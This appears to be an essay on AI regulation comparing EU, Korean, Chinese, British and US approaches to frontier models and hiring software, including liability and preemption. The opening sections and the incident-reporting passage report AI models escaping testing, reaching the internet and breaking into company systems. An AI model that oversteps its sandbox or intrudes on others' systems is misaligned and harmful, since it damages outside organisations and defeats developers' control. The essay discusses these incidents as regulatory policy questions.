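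Anthropic's Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. It had found information online and guessed login details, apparently treating the companies as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

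Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, reject the popular description of these events but accept that the systems pose risks. For a regulator, the description matters less than the result. If a model breaks into a company's systems, the company needs protection whether the model was pursuing a goal of its own or had misunderstood its instructions.

The incidents are a serious problem for a law based only on use, because a developer testing its own model is not hiring, lending or doing anything else on the EU's high-risk list, and it has no customer whose use the law could classify. The incidents also support Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on context, because a model that can break into a network does no damage on a computer with no outside connection. The obvious precautions are therefore better isolation and closer monitoring. Only the developer can take these precautions,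 and it has to take them before release.

Shavell's conditions suggest that liability could work quite well for incidents of this size, because the injured companies know who was responsible, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can afford to pay. But the law may let developers avoid liability. Soares quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who notes that under the EU's Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether that defence should be enough, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the loss of control.

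The Commission withdrew its proposal for a broader European law on AI liability, which would have had to settle such questions. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation since the incidents. Such a law would be useful for harms that developers can afford to pay for. But if a model in testing shut down a national power grid, Shavell's problem would return, because the damage could exceed what the company was worth.

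### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

European regulators are trying to use the rules they already have. The Commission's AI Office formally asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the office considered them insufficient. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December or January.

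Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identifies the main legal question as whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. Küsters reads this as exempting tests before a model reaches the market.

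Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues for a narrower exemption that ends once a company deploys a model, even if only its own staff can use it. Andrš also warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts models they keep to themselves. On Apollo Research's reading, the Act could cover an unreleased model that a developer's engineers use every day to write software, but not a newer one that has only been run in tests. The Hugging Face case might then depend on what OpenAI's staff had been doing with the internal model before it escaped.

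The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory, and these developers were trying to keep their models inside one. The fact that Hugging Face is a real company therefore does not settle whether the exemption applies.

The Commission told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the first large training run. Stanciuc adds that, according to people familiar with the matter, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That reading would fit the purpose of the rules, since loss of control is one of the risks that developers must assess. However, the Act is built around products and markets, and Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply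 before release.

Even if the Commission wins that argument, some of its strongest powers are of little use against an unreleased model, because it can only restrict, withdraw or recall models that are on the European market. In Soares's article, Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out another weakness, which is that a developer can announce that it has shut down the model in question and is now using a different one. He suggests that regulators make clear what precautions they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

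The Commission also depends on developers to report incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about some, but Soares says the company did not submit a required report about one in May, when its models escaped from testing and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. A fine for not reporting would at least avoid the dispute about market access, because the regulator would not have to withdraw anything.

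### What each approach misses

Capability rules miss harmful software that is simple. An employer could train a small statistical model on a million old job applications, using 1,000 facts about each applicant and going through the data 100 times. By the formula that frontier laws use for larger models:

6 × 1,000 × 1,000,000 × 100 = 6 × 10^11 FLOP

California's threshold is more than 100 trillion times higher than that, and an ordinary laptop could do it in minutes. If the old decisions favoured men, the model could still reject thousands of women. Toner and Fist, who support some frontier regulation, acknowledge that discrimination and disinformation do not come mainly from the most advanced systems, so a government that regulated only those systems would neglect those harms. Changing the threshold cannot solve this, because a law that covered every model powerful enough to discriminate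 would also cover a spreadsheet.

Use-based rules have the opposite gap, because a developer can train a model, use it for months in its own research and lose control of it without selling it for a listed purpose. Adding "AI research" to the list would not help much, because the danger depends on the model. A frontier company that gives its strongest model access to its own computers needs supervision, but the listing would also cover a university that uses a small model to sort its research papers, which needs none.

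Foreseeable harms mostly call for rules about particular uses and injuries, which legislators can correct as the results come in. Catastrophic harms need duties on the developers of the most capable models, starting before release, along with preparations by everyone who might be attacked. Harms between the two need some of both. A criminal who uses AI to shut down one hospital causes a familiar kind of harm, but how often this happens may depend on what the latest models can do.

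### Does catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics think governments have been distracted from the harm AI already does. After Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, an opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc (2023) argued that the discussion had taken "a wrong turn" towards frontier models and looked increasingly like "safety washing". On this view, talking about hypothetical disasters lets companies appear responsible while they avoid rules on the harm their products already do. *AI Risks* (2023) describes a debate among factions with different motives, including business revenue and national security, and warns that lawmakers who don't recognise these motives may also overlook the real consequences.

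The charge is plausible because legislators have limited time and regulators have limited staff, and some events fit it. In the summer of 2026, the EU began enforcing its rules for the most capable models on schedule but postponed those for hiring software by 16 months. The US federal government arranged to test frontier models before release while abandoning disparate-impact enforcement.

But these events have better explanations. The EU postponed its high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards were late, and the same amendment added a ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes. The Trump administration opposes disparate-impact law even in cases unrelated to AI. Colorado weakened its discrimination law after complaints about the burden on business, and the replacement does not regulate frontier models.

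A state can regulate both discrimination and catastrophic risk, and Illinois is the clearest example. Its law on discrimination by hiring software took effect in January 2026, and its governor signed a frontier safety law six months later. California has also passed a frontier law and adopted rules on automated decisions. These examples can't show whether either state would have done more about discrimination if nobody had been worried about catastrophe.

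Rules for foreseeable harms and rules for catastrophic ones are more likely to compete for staff than for attention. Measuring a hiring tool's pass rates takes different skills from testing whether a model can attack a network, and in Europe different bodies will do most of this work, with the AI Office supervising the large models and national authorities supervising the hiring tools. The risk is greater in an American state where one attorney general enforces both sets of rules. If that office has only two people who understand AI, investigating a frontier company could occupy them for a year, and complaints about hiring software would have to wait.

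## Must a government choose, and what happens when the approaches meet?

A government can regulate both the company that trains a frontier model and the employer that uses it to screen CVs. The EU and South Korea do both in a single statute, while China and the United Kingdom combine older laws with newer arrangements for AI. In the United States, the states wrote most of the rules, and the federal government is trying to override some of them.

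Combining approaches creates a new difficulty, which is that one company often cannot do its duty without information that only another company has.

### Duties along the EU's supply chain

In the recruitment example, a frontier company supplies a model, a small firm builds the screener around it, and an employer uses the screener. The AI Act requires the frontier company to inform the small firm, and the small firm to inform the employer.

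Article 53 of the EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models, including frontier companies, to give documentation to firms that intend to build the models into their own systems. The documentation must enable those firms to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's policy on acceptable uses, the technical means of connecting it to other software, and the type and origin of the training data. Companies that signed the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also promised to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

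This list, in Annex XII, omits the methods the developer used to detect identifiable biases in its data, which the small firm would want to know. Annex XI, a separate list of what the developer must keep ready for the AI Office, includes them where applicable. The AI Office can therefore find out how the frontier company looked for bias, but the firm that has to check a hiring tool for bias has no clear right to the same information.

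Article 25 of the EU AI Act may help once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. It requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the maker needs. But a firm with 20 customers has little bargaining power against a frontier company, which can offer everybody the same standard contract and refuse to disclose trade secrets. The AI Office can publish model contract terms, but they are voluntary.

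A firm that builds on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may get even less information, because developers of free and open-source models do not have to supply the Article 53 documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The firm can at least test and retrain the model itself.

An employer can take on the developer's duties by ranking CVs with a chatbot sold only for drafting letters, by putting its own name on a high-risk system, or by substantially modifying one. The original developer must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out any high-risk use. The employer using the drafting chatbot could therefore have all the developer's duties but no right to the documents it needs to fulfil them. This is fair to the chatbot's developer, which never agreed to the use, and the employer would be sensible to buy a system designed to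 screen CVs instead.

It takes much more to become the developer of the underlying model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the small firm fine-tunes a model that uses 50 billion parameters per token, on 100 million tokens of old job applications:

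6 × 5 × 10^10 × 10^8 = 3 × 10^19 FLOP

If the original training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the firm would have to do over 300,000 times as much fine-tuning to reach a third of that. It therefore remains responsible only for the screener. The one-third threshold is sensible for catastrophic risk, but even this small amount of fine-tuning could teach a model the prejudices of the recruiters who handled the old applications.

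Information also has to pass back up the chain. The employer must monitor the screener and tell the small firm about risks and serious incidents, which include breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The small firm must report such incidents to a national authority. But the employer's recruiter reads only the top 30 CVs, so they may never notice a problem. The Act also does not require the small firm to tell the frontier company that its model marks women down, although the frontier company may be the only one able to fix the fault for every other customer.

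Regulators can get around one of these gaps. If a national authority cannot finish investigating the screener because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. Whether this works for hiring tools will depend on how quickly the authorities learn to cooperate. They cannot enforce the hiring rules for another year.

### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

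South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and resembles the EU's law. For "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, businesses must manage the risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users and arrange human supervision. The Act also requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for dealing with safety incidents. The government's decree sets the threshold for these models at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

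The Korean duties apply to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. An employer that only buys a screening tool is a user under the Act, so most of the duties do not apply to it. The employer still has to obey employment and data protection law, but the Korean AI statute requires much less of it than the European one does. Enforcement is also lenient. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose any fines for at least the first year.

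China regulates particular services and harms. It has had rules for recommendation algorithms since 2022, for synthetic media and public generative AI services since 2023, and for labelling generated content since September 2025. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public generally has to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

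The technical standard for these assessments sets a numerical pass mark, which American and European frontier rules lack. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions and have people check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the checked answers must be acceptable. A sample of 1,000 measures the true rate to within about two percentage points. The test covers discrimination by sex, age and ethnicity, but also political content that the state wants to suppress, so a high score is poor evidence that a model is safe in the sense used elsewhere.

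The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives a Chinese job applicant some protection. It requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair, and lets people demand an explanation and refuse a fully automated decision that greatly affects them. The generative AI rules do not cover models that a company keeps from the public, so they do not apply to accidents while those models are being tested. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the internet regulator took action against more than 3,500 AI products. The government announced plans in 2026 for broader AI legislation, but China still has no general AI law.

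The United Kingdom relies on regulators that predate modern AI. The Equality Act 2010 covers discrimination by software as well as by people, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has enforced data protection law. In 2024 the ICO reported on audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others inferred people's sex and ethnicity from their names. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. The ICO needed neither an AI statute nor a complaint from a rejected applicant, and it achieved more than New York City did with a law written specifically for AI hiring tools.

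Britain's approach is weaker for frontier models. The AI Security Institute can test a model and publish the results, but it depends on developers for access and cannot order them to hold a model back.

| | The hiring tool | The frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| EU | High-risk duties from December 2027, data protection and discrimination law | Binding duties, stricter above 10^25 FLOP |
| South Korea | High-impact duties, mostly on developers | Binding safety duty from 10^26 FLOP |
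| China | Data protection law | Filing and assessment for public services |
| United Kingdom | Discrimination and data protection law | Voluntary testing by AISI |
| United States | Discrimination law and some state AI laws | Three state laws and voluntary federal testing |

### The American conflict over preemption

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject. This is called preemption. Congress has not used it against state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill.

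President Trump then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cites Colorado's 2024 discrimination law as an example of a rule that might force models to produce false results.

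An executive order cannot repeal a state law. *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), by the law firm ZwillGen, explains that states can keep enforcing their laws unless a court or Congress stops them. The task force began work in January 2026. It had filed no lawsuits when Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* appeared, partly because the Commerce Department was supposed to identify suitable laws to challenge first. The Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado in April, and Colorado replaced its law before any court had ruled.

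The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed another route in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the FTC's draft policy statement, under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The administration has therefore pressured states without settling the legal question, which makes Congress the more important place to watch.

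In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which was 269 pages long according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) in *US Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes a bargain in which frontier companies would face federal transparency duties and licensed private auditors, and states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply general laws, such as those on discrimination or negligence.

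The draft met opposition from both parties. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the preemption. The sponsors never introduced the full draft as a bill. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (23 July 2026) reports that they turned its frontier rules into the narrower FRONTIER Act.

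Neither text was law in early December. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee and will expire when the current Congress ends in January unless Congress passes it first. If it expires, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in a House that Democrats control.

### Where development ends and use begins

The Great American AI Act draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" development. It defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a legal analysis of the draft, argues that courts would probably find the line between the frontier company and the employer less clear than this definition makes it sound.

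He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a 2012 Supreme Court case. Federal law stopped states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. The Court held that the sales ban was in effect an order to slaughterhouses, so federal law overrode it. By the same reasoning, a federal law could override a state rule on using AI if companies could realistically obey the state rule only by changing how they train their models.

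A state might ban the sale of hiring tools whose scores differ by sex beyond a set limit. If a small firm selling such a tool could comply by removing career breaks from its scoring instructions, the rule would look like regulation of use. If the bias could be removed only by retraining the frontier model the tool is built on, the model's developer could argue that the same rule regulated development. Whether the law survived a legal challenge could then depend on whether the bias can be removed without retraining, and that might change from one year's models to the next.

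The table gives likely outcomes for several state laws. Its entries for the Great American AI Act follow Bullock's reading, except the entry for Illinois's hiring law, which he does not discuss. Some commentators expected the draft to override only the three frontier laws.

| State law | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Overridden | Mostly overridden |
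| California's AB 2013, on disclosing training data | Overridden | Probably survives |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Overridden | Probably survives |
| Child-safety rules for chatbots | Unclear | Survive |
| Illinois's law on discrimination by hiring software | Probably survives | Survives |

Colorado's inclusion is surprising because most of its law's duties fall on employers and other deployers. Its requirement that developers document their training data is the most likely to be challenged, and a court might strike down that part and leave the rest.

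According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers on three subjects related to catastrophic risk from frontier AI: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. California's whistleblower rules might therefore survive even if most of SB 53 did not. In return, the bill would require yearly audits of large developers and continuous assessment of the very largest ones by a licensed body.

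The federal bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the summary describes a power to raise that threshold but none to lower it. This weakness matters more since Anthropic disclosed how little compute many of its models took. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the threshold. A state that tried to cover them might then face a lawsuit arguing that Congress had barred states from regulating the subject. Much would depend on whether a court read "frontier AI" to mean only the models that the federal law covers.

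Trahan proposed a change on 19 November that would reduce this risk. Under "floor preemption", the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted ten days later that she had not released the full text. The wording will matter because one law can be stronger in some respects and weaker in others. If the federal deadline for reporting incidents were 15 days, New York's 72-hour deadline would be stricter. But New York has no whistleblower rules, so a court that compared whole statutes might disagree with one that compared them clause by clause.

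### Is one national rule better?

Supporters of preemption want to spare companies what Scott Peters, a Democratic member of Congress, calls a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. An economist at CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. He expects about $561 billion of that, or 94%, to come from extra tax revenue due to faster adoption of AI. The total therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

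Differing state and local laws are also a smaller problem for frontier companies than for employers. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definitions, so a developer can write one safety framework for all three and follow the shortest reporting deadline that applies to each incident. Hiring laws differ much more. An employer recruiting in New York City, Chicago and Denver faces three different tests of whether its software is covered, and has to arrange a bias audit in one city and an explanation and human review in another. The federal proposals would mainly remove the frontier laws, which are already similar, and leave most hiring rules in place.

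A better argument for federal law is that the federal government can do things a state cannot. Bullock points out that Illinois's audit law gives no agency clear power to write detailed rules for auditors, who are paid by the companies they check. He thinks the auditors could end up competing to be lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards and draw on classified knowledge about weapons.

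Without such a law, the federal government used export controls on 12 June to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock describes the powers behind the order as legally questionable and not designed for frontier AI. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have to give the developer its reasons in a written order, defend them at a hearing if challenged, and renew a final order every 90 days. Congress could do this without overriding state laws on other subjects, so Bullock supports the federal framework but opposes the draft's broad preemption.

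### The price of combining

Companies and public bodies can end up doing similar work twice. A European city council that buys the screener may have to assess its effects under both data protection law and the AI Act, and the frontier company documents the same model for the AI Office and for its customers. Most of this duplication is paperwork, which governments can reduce by accepting one document for several purposes, as the EU's 2026 amendment does for parts of the council's assessments.

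Disputes over responsibility are harder to fix. If the screener rejects women unfairly, the employer can blame the small firm's instructions, and the small firm can blame the model. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software sold after 9 December 2026, provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data but not for failing to get a job, so it will not settle these disputes. Colorado's rule that courts divide fault between developer and deployer is a better answer, though the applicant still has to find enough evidence to sue.

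The most serious difficulty is finding staff. In every EU country, a market regulator, a data protection authority and an equality body could all want to examine the screener, and each would need somebody able to test a language model. A small country may have only a handful of such people in its civil service. It would help if one technical team tested hiring tools for all three bodies, while each kept its own legal powers. If a government can't afford even that team, another statute will mostly add to companies' paperwork.

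Relying on one approach would save some of this money, but only by skipping necessary work. Without rules on hiring, the small firm might never compare men's scores with women's. If there were no rules on models, the firm would have to accept whatever information the frontier company chose to give it, and nobody would have to check whether the same model could help someone attack a hospital.
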